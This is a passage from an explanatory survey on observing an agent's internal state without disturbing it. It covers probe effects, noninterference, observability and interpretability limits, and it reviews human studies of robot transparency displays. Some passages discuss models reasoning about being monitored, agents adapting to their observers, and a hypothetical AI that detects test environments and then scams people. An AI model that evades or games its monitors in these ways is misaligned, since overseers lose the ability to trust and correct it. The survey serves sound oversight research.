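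Copying several components at once raises another problem if they share no clock. The Chandy-Lamport algorithm has each component record its own state while the system keeps running, then combines the records into a consistent picture. But the system may never have been in the recorded state, as Leue (2001) points out in *Distributed Systems*. Suppose the planner switches its goal to the charging dock, and a moment later the memory marks a corridor as blocked. If neither event influenced the other, the combined record may show the blocked corridor alongside the old goal, a combination that was possible but never occurred.

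Pike, Wegmann and colleagues (2012), in *Copilot*, wanted to monitor aircraft systems without changing a program's function or timing. Inserting code into the program would alter its timing, so they run the monitor as a separate process in its own time slots and have it sample the program's variables. Sampling can cause both false alarms and missed faults. Suppose a variable should repeat the cycle 0, 1, 1. If the monitor misses the second 0 in the correct sequence 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, it records 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and raises a false alarm. If it reads the first 1 twice in the faulty sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, it records a correct sequence and misses the fault. Pike and colleagues reduce the problem by giving the monitor and the program a shared clock and a fixed schedule. Any reported violation then indicates a real fault in the program, the monitor or their synchronisation, though a faulty program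 can still pass.

Hardware can avoid the delay by reading the traffic between processor and memory. According to Thane, the equipment is expensive because it has to fit one target, and engineers must plan for it early. It also picks up only low-level signals at the edge of the chip, so it misses the working data that processors increasingly keep inside. A hybrid uses a few software instructions to send significant events to the monitoring hardware, but those instructions have to stay in the finished product because removing them would change the timing.

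Thane generally advises including software probes in the design and leaving them in. The robot's designers could reserve the spare 2 ms of each cycle for reading and use up that time whether or not anyone reads. Attaching an observer would then not change the timing, but the robot would have no slack left. Designers can safely remove a probe later only if the other tasks keep the same start, finish and output times. Leaving test code in can also be dangerous. Thane mentions test procedures for railway signals that change the signals and could cause an accident if they ran by mistake.

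Pathfinder's team had kept its tracing tools in the flight software on purpose. Reeves's team used those tools to reproduce the resets on the ground in less than 18 hours.

Another option is to record just enough of a run to repeat it, and do the computationally intensive reading during the repeat. *Non-intrusive on-the-fly data race detection using execution replay* (Ronsse and De Bosschere, 2000) uses this method to find data races, bugs where parts of a program access shared data in an uncontrolled order. The paper reports almost no probe effect. But an observer that examines a replay of an agent's run will find a harmful action only after the agent has taken it.

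### Feedback

Even a perfectly timed reading can change the run if somebody acts on it. The input then depends partly on earlier readings:

*i*(*t*) = *h*(*e*(*t*), *o*(0), …, *o*(*t*−1))

Here *e*(*t*) is whatever arrives from the outside world, and *h* combines it with the effects of the readings. The observer still has no write access to the planner, but *o* now reaches *f* through *i*.

*The cognitive companion* has this structure. The agent's next response is *M*(*T*, *H*, *G*), where *M* is the language model, *T* the task, *H* the history so far and *G* any guidance the companion has inserted. The version that reads hidden states added no measured computing time, but this has no bearing on noninterference. Any guidance the companion inserts changes the agent's input, by design.

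A more realistic guarantee for an observer that intervenes is that it has no effect unless its alarm sounds. Goguen and Meseguer define a conditional form of noninterference that can express this guarantee, though they developed it for permissions that change over time. Pike and colleagues make the same exception, forbidding a monitor to change a program's behaviour unless the program has violated its specification.

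The promise is less useful when false alarms are common. If repeated readings set off the alarm on most harmless trips, as in the first section's calculation, the observer could alter all the trips that had false alarms.

A designer may also want the observer to affect the planner only through a person. The companion has a mode in which a human operator receives the alert and decides what to do. Ordinary noninterference can't express this rule, because it can only forbid or allow the observer's effect on the planner, not limit it to one route.

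Rushby treats the same problem in an encryption device, where messages may pass from one side to the other only through the encrypting unit or a separate channel for addresses. The test that works, which he credits to Haigh and Young, considers what happens after each action. Under this test, a reading in the robot may affect the planner only if the operator acts in between. Passing the test wouldn't show that the operator used judgment, since a person who approves every alert without reading it would also pass. Rushby treats what the intermediary must do as a separate problem.

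### Training

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce an error. For each weight, the training program calculates the gradient, which measures how a small change in the weight would affect the error, and then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error.

A planner with a single weight *w* and an error of (*w* − 3)² has its lowest error at *w* = 3. If an observer reads *w* and the developer adds a penalty of half the square of the reading, the total becomes (*w* − 3)² + ½*w*², which is lowest at *w* = 2. Training therefore produces a different planner, even though the observer never writes to it. Training a component on its own readings may also make them stop tracking the property they were supposed to measure.

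A developer who trains a probe and a network together can change the network unintentionally. The gradient of the probe's error can run back through the activations and into the network's weights, so the network learns partly to reduce that error. To prevent this, the developer can block the gradient at the link, so that the training program treats the activations as fixed numbers while it adjusts the probe. Alain and Bengio's comparison of a probe to a thermometer depends on this separation if the probe and the network train together. However, blocking the gradient also means that the probe's error no longer trains the network to represent the property where a probe could find it.

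A reading can still serve as a reward when gradients are blocked. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number attached to an attempt, and the training program can use it without passing any gradient through the probe. Using readings to choose between finished models has a similar effect. If a developer trains ten planners and deploys the one with the lowest readings, the readings determine which planner is used, even though they haven't changed any weights.

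Keeping the observer's output out of training therefore means keeping it out of the rewards, the selection of training data and the choice of model. The developer must then give up the most direct way to correct a bad tendency the observer reveals, which is to train against the reading. Even a developer who studies the readings and then rewrites the training data lets them influence training to some extent, so in practice this remedy is a matter of degree.

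### Can an unaware agent adapt?

According to SARL's documentation, an agent that cannot detect its observers cannot adapt its behaviour to them. This is true of a fixed program if its state and inputs are the same whether or not an observer is attached, because *f* then gives the same result.

The component's behaviour stays the same here because reading its state makes no difference to how it runs. Having no information about the observer would not be enough, since the control loop that finished 3 ms late had none and its behaviour still changed.

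The argument is weaker for a component that can learn of the observer, as a language model can from its instructions or training data. Developers have reported deployed models reasoning about being monitored. *The cognitive companion* describes a design that keeps the agent "unaware of the Companion's explicit presence". But the Companion's guidance enters the agent's context, and advice that arrives just after the agent starts repeating itself is evidence that something is reading its work.

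A component can also learn from the consequences of an observer's actions, even if it has no concept of an observer. Suppose the delivery robot's observer halts the motors whenever the plan includes a certain stairwell, and the planner keeps statistics on which routes end in delays. After enough halts, the planner will route around the stairwell, adapting to the observer as it would to a door that sticks.

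Part of SARL's conclusion still holds. A planner that gets no sign of whether the observer is currently attached cannot behave differently when observed, so if it has learned to avoid the stairwell, it will avoid it either way. To preserve this property, a team has to keep every sign of the observer's current status out of the agent's inputs, including differences in speed if the agent can measure them.

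The team could also leave the observer attached all the time, as Thane recommends for software probes, so that its status never varies. This uses computation on every run, and the planner could still gradually fit its behaviour to the observer.

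## What can be inferred from a state that has been read

Even if every reading from the delivery robot's observer connection is exact and current, and the planner runs as it would without the observer, the observer may be unable to work out where the robot is, why it chose its route or what it will do next. A better instrument would help answer only some of these questions.

### Which variable, and for how long

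Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems, defines exactly what can be inferred from a set of readings. Kalman (1960), in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, defines a system's state as the smallest set of numbers that is enough to predict its future behaviour. A quantity in that state is observable if measurements over a finite time determine its exact value.

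Let the robot roll down a straight corridor at constant speed. Its state consists of its position *p*, in metres, and its velocity *v*, in metres per step:

*p*(*t*+1) = *p*(*t*) + *v*(*t*)

*v*(*t*+1) = *v*(*t*)

An observer that reads only the robot's position might get 12 m at one step and 14 m at the next. It can then calculate that the robot is moving at 2 m per step, so it has the whole state. An observer that reads only the velocity gets 2 m per step every time, whether the robot started at the 12 m mark or the 40 m mark. It can calculate how far the robot has travelled but cannot determine where the robot is.

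Kalman's test gives the same answer without trying out numbers. The two equations form a matrix *A* with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). A row *C* picks out what the observer reads, and *CA* expresses the next reading in terms of the starting state. With two unknowns, the observer needs the rows *C* and *CA* to have a rank of 2, which means that neither is a multiple of the other.

| The observer reads | *C* | *CA* | Rank | Can it recover the whole state? |
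|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | Yes, after two readings |
| Velocity | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | No, the position stays unknown |

For *n* state variables, the test requires the rows *C*, *CA* and so on up to *CA*ⁿ⁻¹ to have rank *n* together. The lecture notes *Controllability and Observability* explain why further rows never raise the rank. For example, if two readings of the velocity do not determine the position, more readings will not either.

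A summary can hide as much as a badly chosen variable. Suppose the planner holds separate delay estimates for the lift and the stairs, both fixed during a trip, and the observer reads only their total. Every reading is the same, so the observer cannot recover the two estimates. According to Gilbert (1963), an unobservable system has modes of behaviour that nobody can determine by measuring the available outputs.

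The interval between readings matters too. Kalman shows that a fully controllable system can stop being so if the controller acts on it only at certain regular intervals. His principle of duality, which turns results about control into results about observation, implies that readings at such intervals can also lose information. For example, if a robot circles a loop of corridors once a minute and an observer reads its position once a minute, the readings are the same as they would be for a parked robot.

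All this assumes that the observer knows *A* and that nothing outside disturbs the robot. If somebody shoved the robot 1 m forward between the readings of 12 and 14, only 1 m of the 2 m change came from its own motion. The rank test also requires a linear system, in which each new value is a weighted sum of old ones. Neural networks are not linear, so the test cannot be applied to them directly. But an observer reading a network still cannot distinguish two states that produce the same readings for as long as it reads.

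Someone who sees only a system's inputs and outputs can infer less about it than someone who also reads its internal state. Kalman (1963) shows in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* that such a person can identify only the part of a linear system that the inputs can influence and the outputs can reveal. For some systems whose rules change over time, the inputs and outputs do not even show whether the system is stable, because a stable system and an unstable one would respond identically to the same inputs from rest. This is a good argument for reading internal state, but it leaves open how much of the reasoning that state contains.

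### A snapshot without its history

A complete state is enough to predict a system's response to future inputs. Kalman remarks that how a system's moving particles reached their present positions is "immaterial" to where they go next. But a manager who wants to know why the robot took the stairs needs to know how it reached its present state.

An observer can sometimes work out an earlier state by running the rules backwards. A robot that is now at 14 m and moves 2 m per step was at 12 m one step ago, provided nothing pushed it. This works because each state of the rolling robot has only one possible predecessor, whereas a planner can reach the same stored choice from different estimates. Suppose it estimates 40 seconds for the stairs and 41 for the lift, stores "stairs" and discards both estimates. It would have ended in the same state if the lift estimate had been 90 seconds, so even a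 perfect copy of that state won't show whether the choice was close.

The reason for a goal can be lost in the same way. If either a low battery or an operator's instruction can set the goal to the charging dock, and the planner doesn't record which one did, the resulting state is the same in both cases.

An observer that had read and stored the two estimates before the planner discarded them could later report that the choice was close. A reasoning trace such as Meta-AQUA's would also work if it included the estimates.

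### A value needs a code

The number 214 in a field named `goal` means room 214 because a programmer decided that it would. An observer relies on that decision whenever it reads the field. If a later version of the software uses the field for shelf numbers, the observer will still read the number correctly but will misinterpret it.

The same state can also take the form of quite different numbers. Suppose the rolling robot's software stores the sum and the difference of position and velocity in place of the two values themselves:

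*a* = *p* + *v*

*b* = *p* − *v*

A robot could store the sum and difference of its position and velocity instead of the two values themselves, without changing how it moves. At 12 m and moving 2 m per step, it would store 14 and 10. An observer that knows the code can recover the position as (14 + 10)/2 = 12 and the velocity as (14 − 10)/2 = 2. Without the code, the observer might conclude that the robot is at 14 m and moving 10 m per step.

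Kalman calls the choice of such coordinates arbitrary because many sets of numbers describe the same system. The lecture notes *Controllability and Observability* prove that a reversible change of coordinates does not affect observability. The recoding therefore destroys no information, and any remaining difficulty is in interpretation.

A neural network learns its internal code during training, and nobody documents that code, so researchers have to reconstruct parts of it. They can, for instance, train a linear probe on activations from cases where they know the answer. The probe then depends on the cases they chose. If the robot in every training example headed for the dock because its battery was low, a probe for "heading for the dock" may detect "low battery" instead. Both interpretations would fit the probe's output until, for example, an operator sent a fully charged robot to the dock.

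A more flexible decoder does not remove the problem. Activation Oracles are trained to answer questions about a model's internal state from its activations. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* describes them as closer to a learned interface than to an explanation of the mechanism, and says they might hallucinate the reasoning they are supposed to monitor. Even a fluent answer about the robot's goal would need to be checked against cases where the goal is known independently. The post accepts that these tools may be useful, which seems fair, because a decoder can be accurate enough for an alarm even if nobody understands why it works.

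### A state can accompany a decision without causing it

Suppose the observer has the right code and finds that whenever the goal field contains "dock", the robot drives to the dock. Two designs would produce this record:

- In design A, a low battery sets the goal field to "dock", and the motors follow the field.
- In design B, a low battery sets the goal field to "dock" for the display, and a separate battery alarm sends the motors to the dock.

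Battery, field and movement change together in both designs. More readings of these three will not distinguish the designs, because both give the same readings on every normal trip.

An intervention would distinguish design A from design B. If someone overwrites the field with "room 214" when the battery is low, the robot heads for room 214 under design A but still drives to the dock under design B. An observer that is not allowed to write cannot run this test, so the restriction that protects the planner also prevents the observer from finding out which parts of the planner's state matter.

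In ordinary software, an engineer can get around this by reading the program to see whether the motor commands depend on the field. A fault may also serve as an experiment. If a memory error changes the field while the battery is low and the robot still drives to the dock, that is evidence for design B. But the observer has to wait for such a fault and rule out that it changed anything else.

The most practical way is to keep the observer on the working robot read-only and have developers intervene on a copy of the planner. Neural networks suit this well because developers can copy them exactly, and researchers have tested causes in networks by altering activations. The results support a claim about the working planner only to the extent that the copy ran under similar conditions. For example, software that uses a field to steer the motors on a test bench might ignore that field when an emergency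 routine takes over.

### Reasoning outside the component

Suppose the planner queries the memory about whether the east corridor is free, and the memory returns that it is not. The planner's state now contains "east corridor: blocked", but the grounds for that answer, perhaps a single delay three weeks ago, are in the memory. An observer with perfect access only to the planner can therefore read the memory's conclusion but not the grounds for it.

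An observer may be able to infer more from a series of readings than from a single one. For example, an observer that reads only position can work out velocity over time, because velocity affects position. Similarly, a series of replies from the memory could reveal that it always treats a corridor as blocked for a month after one delay. The replies would not reveal a record about a corridor that the planner never asks about.

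A similar problem arises when an agent built around a language model writes its plan to a file and later reads it one line at a time. Between readings, the model's activations may contain little more than the file's name and the current step. Someone monitoring those activations would also need the file to learn what comes next.

Part of the procedure may even be in the robot's surroundings. Suppose the robot always picks up the leftmost parcel on a shelf. It then delivers the parcels in their order on the shelf, from left to right, although no component holds a list. Anyone who rearranges the parcels changes the order of deliveries without changing the robot's software.

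Engineers can add observer connections to the memory, have another observer read the files, and photograph the shelf. Access gets harder when the agent calls a service that another company runs, and at some point the designers have to decide which part of the world they are willing to leave unread.

### What a component cannot describe about itself

A designer might ask the planner to report its own state to get around the obstacles that outside observers face, but the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no calculating machine can do this completely and in time. A machine may describe its state at a given moment, but it cannot finish the description before that moment has passed. It can therefore give a complete account of its past, but not of its future.

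A component's memory also limits how fully it can describe itself. A component with *n* bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. If it reserves *k* of those bits for a description of itself, the description can take at most 2ᵏ forms. With 1,000 bits in total and 900 for the description, each form has to stand for 2¹⁰⁰ states on average. A description that distinguished every state would use all 1,000 bits, leaving the planner no memory for planning.

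A separate observer has its own memory and processing time, so it can hold an exact copy of the planner's state at one moment and analyse it while the planner keeps running. If it also has the planner's rules and upcoming inputs, and computes faster than the planner, it can work out what the planner will do before the planner does it. The observer still cannot describe itself completely, so adding one does not give the robot as a whole a full account of its own state.

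Prediction becomes harder once the observer can affect what it predicts. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) argue that in a deterministic universe, where the present fixes the future, an observer outside the universe could in principle predict every future state, but a subsystem inside it could not always do so.

A prediction can become wrong if the planner it describes responds to it. If a planner turns right whenever a screen shows the prediction "left", and left whenever it shows "right", no prediction on the screen can be correct, although an observer that did not display its prediction could be right every time. An observer connection keeps predictions from reaching the planner as long as nobody acts on them. Once the observer can halt the motors, its predictions have to account for its own decisions. Even a passive observer on the robot uses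 the same battery, which could matter for a long forecast.

Svozil (2016) connects limits of self-inspection with self-referential paradoxes and incompleteness theorems. He compares measuring a state without disturbing it to Baron Munchausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair. His subject is physics, and the limits set by quantum effects do not stop a computer from copying a memory cell.

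These arguments have modest practical force for a delivery robot. They show that the planner can't describe its own state completely, but it doesn't need to do that to report "room 214". A stronger practical reason to use a separate observer is that a fault in the planner's reporting code won't automatically corrupt the observer's reading.

### Can internal data predict conduct?

Park (2022) argues in *The limited upside of interpretability* that even full access to a network's internals may help little in predicting what an advanced AI will do. Interpretability is the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Park takes the concept of computational irreducibility from work on ecosystems. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can skip its intermediate steps, so the only way to learn its future state is to let it run.

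The rolling robot is reducible because its position after a million steps can be calculated as *p* + 1,000,000*v*, without computing the steps in between. Astronomers can likewise calculate the earth's position far into the future. Ecologists have no such shortcut for predicting what an invasive species will do to a forest, because the outcome depends on a long chain of local interactions. Park expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with broadly human-level abilities, to be similarly irreducible. Its behaviour would arise from a complex network interacting with a complex environment, so the most efficient way to predict it would be to run it in that exact environment.

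Park cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from its parts, as a cautionary example. Almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted it about a year after it began, and Park attributes its failure to irreducibility. He thinks simple models can still reliably predict some things about complex systems, but only a few broad features. He prefers safety measures that don't depend on detailed predictions, such as limiting the actions available to an AI.

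In a reply to Park's post, Erik Jenner agrees that nobody will predict an AGI's detailed actions without running it, but argues that a useful warning requires much less. Someone who roughly understands how AlphaZero, a chess-playing program, searches for moves and evaluates positions can predict that it will win, even though they can't list its moves without running it. Jenner imagines researchers finding a computation that seems to check whether an AI is still in a test environment. They change its output, and the AI begins trying to scam people. He calls this picture unrealistically optimistic, but sees nothing in Park's argument that rules it out. The test requires changing the computation's output, so a read-only observer could find the suspicious computation but not confirm its role.

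A full prediction can require much more information than a warning. If the delivery robot passes ten junctions with three exits each, a full prediction has to specify one of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes, while a warning about the east stairwell requires only a yes or no. Control engineers also accept partial information. *Controllability and Observability* defines a system as "detectable" if its unstable parts are observable, even if the rest is not. After ten steps, a hidden error that halves at every step is less than a thousandth of its original size, so an engineer can often ignore it, but one that doubles at every step is over a thousand times larger.

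A question with a short answer can still be hard. Whether a program will ever stop is a yes-or-no question, but no general method can answer it for every program. The stairwell question is easy once the planner has chosen a route, because the route is in the planner's state before the robot moves and an observer only has to find and decode it. No component has worked out whether a cleaner will leave a trolley in the corridor in ten minutes, so an observer cannot get that answer by reading the agent's state.

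Park's remaining doubt is that researchers who infer an AI's intent from its internals rely on assumptions drawn from the cases they have studied, and those assumptions may fail in a new environment. Beth, another commenter, objects that people predict each other quite well from goals and habits. Park agrees, but says he meant that intentions are hard to identify from access to a brain. His argument is therefore more about how internal states encode intentions than about irreducibility.

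Beren, a commenter who has worked in neuroscience, thinks the code will be easier to find in networks than in brains. In a network, researchers can read every activation exactly, know how it learns and can repeat an experiment on identical copies. A neuroscientist may spend months training mice before taking noisy measurements from a small fraction of their neurons. Beren also suggests that ordinary mismanagement and hype could explain the Human Brain Project's failure.

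Another objection in the same discussion supports Park. Harm might arise from a long interaction between an AI and its surroundings, without any harmful intention inside the AI for a monitor to find. Jenner's examples favour monitoring because they involve deception, where the relevant fact would already be in the network. Park's argument is therefore strong against a monitor meant to predict everything an agent will do, but much weaker against one meant to detect a plan the agent has already formed.

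### Questions for the delivery robot's observer

The answers below assume that an observer reads the planner perfectly but cannot write. The observer can read the planner's whole state unless a row specifies a narrower reading.

| Question | What a perfect read can do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which room number does the goal field contain? | Settle it | The programmer named the field and documented its code |
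| Does the current plan include the east stairwell? | Settle it | The planner has already chosen the steps |
| How fast is the robot moving, if the observer reads only its position? | Settle it after two readings | The velocity affects the position, provided nothing pushes the robot |
| Where is the robot, if the observer reads only its velocity? | Not touch it | Every starting position gives the same readings |
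| Was the choice between stairs and lift close? | Inform it | The planner may have discarded the estimates before the reading |
| Does the goal field steer the motors? | Inform it | The field and the motors may both respond to the battery, and only the program code or an intervention would tell |
| Is a neural planner heading for the dock? | Inform it | The answer depends on the examples behind the probe |
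| Will the robot reach room 214 within five minutes? | Inform it | The plan gives the route, but people and doors can delay the robot |
| Which parcel comes next, if the robot takes the leftmost one from a shelf? | Not touch it | The order exists only on the shelf |
| Did the sender give the right room number? | Not touch it | The planner holds the number, with nothing to compare it against |

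## Experiments with people who watch a robot's internal state

Exact readings of a robot's internal state don't guarantee that the person overseeing it will understand what it is doing. The most direct tests of this come from the University of Bath. In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) compared people who only watched a robot with people who also had a display of its decisions.

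### A plan made of drives

The robot, called R5, is a small tracked vehicle that searches an area for people. It runs Instinct, a planner for cheap, low-power processors. An Instinct plan is a hierarchy with drives at the top. Each drive is a possible goal with a priority, a condition for taking over, and a subplan of smaller steps, down to single actions. If the condition of a higher-priority drive becomes true, that drive interrupts the running subplan. R5 has six drives, listed here from highest to lowest priority.

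| Drive | When it takes over | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | The robot is near an obstacle and has gone long enough without sleeping | Shuts down for a fixed time to save its battery |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | The robot is moving but not scanning | Scans ahead for obstacles |
| Detect Human | Something warm, possibly a person, is ahead | Moves and flashes coloured lights |
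| Emergency Avoid | The corner sensors detect a nearby obstacle | Backs up and turns |
| Roam | The robot is not asleep | Drives around and steers clear of obstacles |

The lights in Detect Human are meant to make a person move in front of the robot. The movement keeps triggering the heat sensor, which confirms that somebody is there.

As the planner runs, it reports on every element of the plan, including whether the element is in progress, has succeeded or has failed. R5 sends these reports over WiFi as a transparency feed, with the elapsed time in milliseconds. The reporting is part of the planner, so programmers don't have to add a logging statement for each element. The same link can also carry commands to the robot, so it is not read-only.

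The program ABOD3 draws the plan as a tree and uses the feed to light up its elements. *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2017) describes a display in which an element flashes when the planner calls it, glows according to how often the planner has used it, and then gradually dims. A planner of this kind may make thousands of calls a minute, so the glow gives viewers time to see what has just happened. Users can also hide branches of the tree to avoid being overloaded. In the experiments, the display showed little more than the six drives.

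R5 avoids two difficulties described in the previous section. A programmer gave the drives readable names, so nobody has to decode them. The elements that light up are also the ones the planner is actually running.

### On video and in person

In the first experiment, 45 people watched a video of about five minutes in which R5 moved around a pen and a researcher interacted with it. The video combined views from both ends of the pen with one from a camera on the robot. Twenty-two people saw only this video, and 23 saw it with the ABOD3 display, synchronised to the robot's movements. Wortham and colleagues had matched the groups beforehand, mainly on gender and the number of programmers. Both groups saw the same recording, so no difference between them could be due to the feed changing the robot's behaviour.

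Participants then answered ten questions. Some asked for impressions, such as whether the robot was thinking and how intelligent it was. Four asked for explanations in the participant's own words:

- What is the robot's task?
- Why does it stop every so often?
- Why do its lights flash?
- What is the person doing?

One researcher, who did not know which group each participant was in, compared the explanations with the robot's actual drives and gave each 0 points if wrong or missing, 1 if partly right and 2 if right. Wortham and colleagues left out the question about stopping, which turned out to be ambiguous because R5 also pauses briefly to scan, so the total ran from 0 to 6. They call this total the accuracy of the mental model, which is the participant's working idea of what the robot does and why.

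The second experiment took place over three days at a science centre in Bristol. Visitors watched R5 in its pen for at least three minutes and could keep watching while they filled in the questionnaire. A large monitor beside the pen showed the live display during some periods and was off during others. The analysis covers 55 adults, 27 of whom had the display.

In the table, *p* is the chance of a difference at least this large if the display had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if *p* is below 0.05.

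| Measure | Video alone | Video with display | *p* | Robot alone | Robot with display | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of mental model | 1.86 | 3.39 | 0.0065 | 1.89 | 3.52 | 0.0013 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 0.67 | 50% | 89% | 0.0011 |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 0.050 | 46% | 56% | 0.50 |
| Rating of intelligence, 1 to 5 | 2.64 | 2.74 | 0.73 | 2.96 | 3.15 | Not significant |

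The gain in accuracy is large in both experiments, at nearly 0.9 standard deviations when calculated from the published means and spreads. It is unlikely to be a fluke, because the same gain appeared with a different audience and a robot in the room.

Scores were still far from perfect. For the second experiment, Wortham and colleagues reworded the question about stopping and included it in the score. They still labelled the total as out of 6, although four questions would allow 8 points. The average of 3.52 is 59% of 6 or 44% of 8. In his 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, Wortham used larger and more international online samples and again found that displays helped, but accuracy did not exceed 59% in any experiment in the thesis.

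Some people badly misread the robot even with the display. *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016), an early report on the video experiment, quotes viewers of the display who had degrees in science or engineering. One thought R5 might be building a 3D map and preparing to throw something into a bucket. Another thought it was aiming for a black spot in a picture. The bucket and the picture were objects in or near the pen, and neither appears in the plan.

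It is also unclear how much of the gain came from reading the robot's state. The on-screen label "Detect Human" nearly answers the question about the robot's task, and it would do so on a printed list too. Neither experiment included a group that saw the names of the drives without the live highlighting, which would have shown whether people learned from what the robot was doing at each moment or just from the labels. The highlighting probably helped viewers understand the flashing lights, since they could see which drive was highlighted at the same time. It helped less with sleep. ABOD3 highlighted the Sleep drive whenever R5 stood still with its lights off, but only one viewer of the display gave sleep as the reason for the stops. The ambiguous wording may partly explain this.

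### Is the robot thinking?

Wortham and colleagues wanted displays of a robot's internal state to protect people from misjudging machines. They start from British principles for robotics, published in 2011, which hold that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". If people can see how a robot works, they might be less likely to treat it as a creature with a mind. In *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility*, Wortham and Theodorou (2017) considered that this could make a companion robot less useful, because people may value its company only if they attribute some agency to it.

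The video experiment had the opposite result. With the display, 15 of 23 people said the robot was thinking, compared with 8 of 22 without it. Wortham and colleagues suggest that people assume moving around a room is easy, so they are surprised by how many decisions it involves.

The result is fragile, because its *p* value is right at the significance threshold and it was one of several comparisons. The difference in Bristol was smaller and not significant. In a later study with a phone app, 10 of 20 people with the app and 11 of 21 without it said the robot was thinking. In the three studies combined, 57% of people with a display said this, compared with 45% of people without one. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size (*p* is about 0.15).

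A "yes" may not be a mistake, either. Someone who has just seen a robot switch between six drives could reasonably call that thinking without believing that the robot has a mind, and the question doesn't separate the two meanings. Ratings of intelligence hardly changed, which suggests that the display did not make people much more impressed with the robot.

Still, in these experiments the display showed no sign of reducing people's tendency to see a mind in the robot. Understanding what a robot does seems to be separate from having a realistic view of what it is, so a designer who wants both can't assume that displaying internal state will make people's view more realistic.

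### The same feed on a phone

Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, built ABOD3-AR, a phone app that shows a robot's plan, because a monitor beside a pen is of little use to someone who meets a robot in a corridor. The user points the camera at the robot, R5, and marks it on the screen, and the app draws its drives next to it in order of priority. Tapping a drive opens the steps below it.

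In a test with 45 people, the 22 who had the app rated R5 as more alive (3.27 against 2.39 on a scale of 1 to 5), more lively (4.14 against 3.30) and more friendly (3.77 against 3.17) than the other 23 did. These were the only significant differences among eleven scales, and only the one for "lively" would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. That difference is also the easiest to explain because, as Rotsidis and colleagues point out, the planner keeps selecting actions even when the robot appears stuck, and the app makes this visible.

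Other evidence conflicts with the "alive" rating. Several people without the app called the robot "he", but nobody with the app did. Rotsidis and colleagues take this as a sign of less anthropomorphism, but the evidence comes from free-text answers. They did not score these answers, so the study also does not measure whether the app made people's mental models more accurate.

The app did affect trust. Of the 20 people with the app, 17 said they would trust a robot like this in their home, compared with 11 of the 20 without it (*p* = 0.038). Rotsidis and colleagues suggest that the app showed people that R5 had no equipment for recording them. But one answer they quote from the app group says the robot was "occasionally taking pictures", so the app did not make this clear to everyone.

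More trust is an improvement only if the robot deserves it. R5 was slow, harmless and working properly, so trusting it was probably reasonable. To find out whether the app helps people trust a robot the right amount, researchers would also need to test it with a robot that sometimes deserves less trust and check whether people with the app notice.

### A robot that speaks its decisions

Wortham and Rogers (2017), in *The Muttering Robot*, replaced the display with speech, for settings where a screen is impractical. The robot announces which behaviour it has selected. In initial experiments, speech improved people's understanding significantly, by about as much as the visual display did, but had no significant effect on their emotional response. Speech can convey much less information than a display, so the similar result suggests that a few well-chosen readings are enough for a general understanding.

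Wortham also reports in his thesis that observers who watched the talking robot on video were much more confident that they understood it. He adds that talking robots may deceive people more easily than silent ones.

People's confidence did not match their accuracy in the earlier experiments either. When people watched the robot on video, the display made them more accurate but hardly more likely to say that they understood the robot's objective. In Bristol, 24 of the 27 people with the display said they understood the objective, although their average score was at best 59%. An overseer who wrongly believes they understand a robot may stop looking for other explanations, so asking people whether a display helped them is a poor substitute for testing what they know.

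The thesis also tested R5 with a simple cover that made it look like a bee. People found the covered robot more intelligent and more likeable, although it behaved almost identically. They also understood it better, possibly because they watched it more closely. But the cover drew attention away from the display, so the display improved their accuracy less.

### Plans that people can edit

Unlike the Bath participants, who could only watch, the people studied in *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) could inspect and change a robot's plan before it ran. A user types a request, such as clearing the table, and a language model turns it into a sequence of steps for a two-armed robot. A high-level step such as "pick and place" contains lower-level ones, such as moving an arm and closing the gripper. The user can try the plan in a simulation before the real robot carries it out.

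Each of the 35 participants did one kitchen task three times, with three versions of the system in varying order:

- **No-Plan** hid the steps, so participants could revise the plan only by rewording their request.
- **Plan-Only** showed the high-level steps but did not let participants open or edit them.
- **Plan+Edit** showed all the steps and let participants go through them one at a time, reorder them and change details such as positions.

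Participants rated Plan+Edit as more transparent than No-Plan, with averages of 4.77 and 4.34 (*p* = 0.026), a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. They also felt more in control with Plan+Edit (*p* = 0.007). Plan-Only did not differ significantly from either of the other versions on either measure.

These ratings measure perceived transparency, and nobody tested whether participants had understood the plan correctly. The comparison also does not separate the effect of seeing a plan from the effect of editing it. A person who can change a step and watch the simulation change can learn what the step does in a way that a read-only display does not allow. Plan+Edit also showed more detail than Plan-Only, so even a clear difference between those two could not have been attributed to editing alone.

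Schroder and colleagues conclude that people need both to see the full plan and to interact with it. The data fit that conclusion but don't establish it, since Plan-Only was not significantly worse than Plan+Edit. Participants also found Plan+Edit more demanding than Plan-Only (*p* = 0.002), and the three versions did not differ significantly in how much of the task people completed.

The displayed plan also did not show why the language model had chosen it. Six participants noticed that similar requests produced different plans, sometimes with steps in an order the robot could not carry out. The display did not show that the model's output varies from one run to the next.

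### Finding a fault

None of these studies planted a hidden fault for people to find. R5 did what its plan called for, and participants only had to describe it. Someone overseeing the delivery robot has a harder job, such as noticing that the robot is heading for the charging dock while the display still shows a delivery to room 214. A study of that job would measure how many faults people catch and how often they raise false alarms, with and without the display.

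In *PerceptTwin* (2026), participants predict whether a robot's plan will succeed after watching either a video of the mapped scene or a simulation of the plan. In one plan, the robot has to put a cone on top of a dumpster that is too high for it to reach. However, the simulation can display error messages, so a participant could answer correctly by reading the message without understanding the plan.

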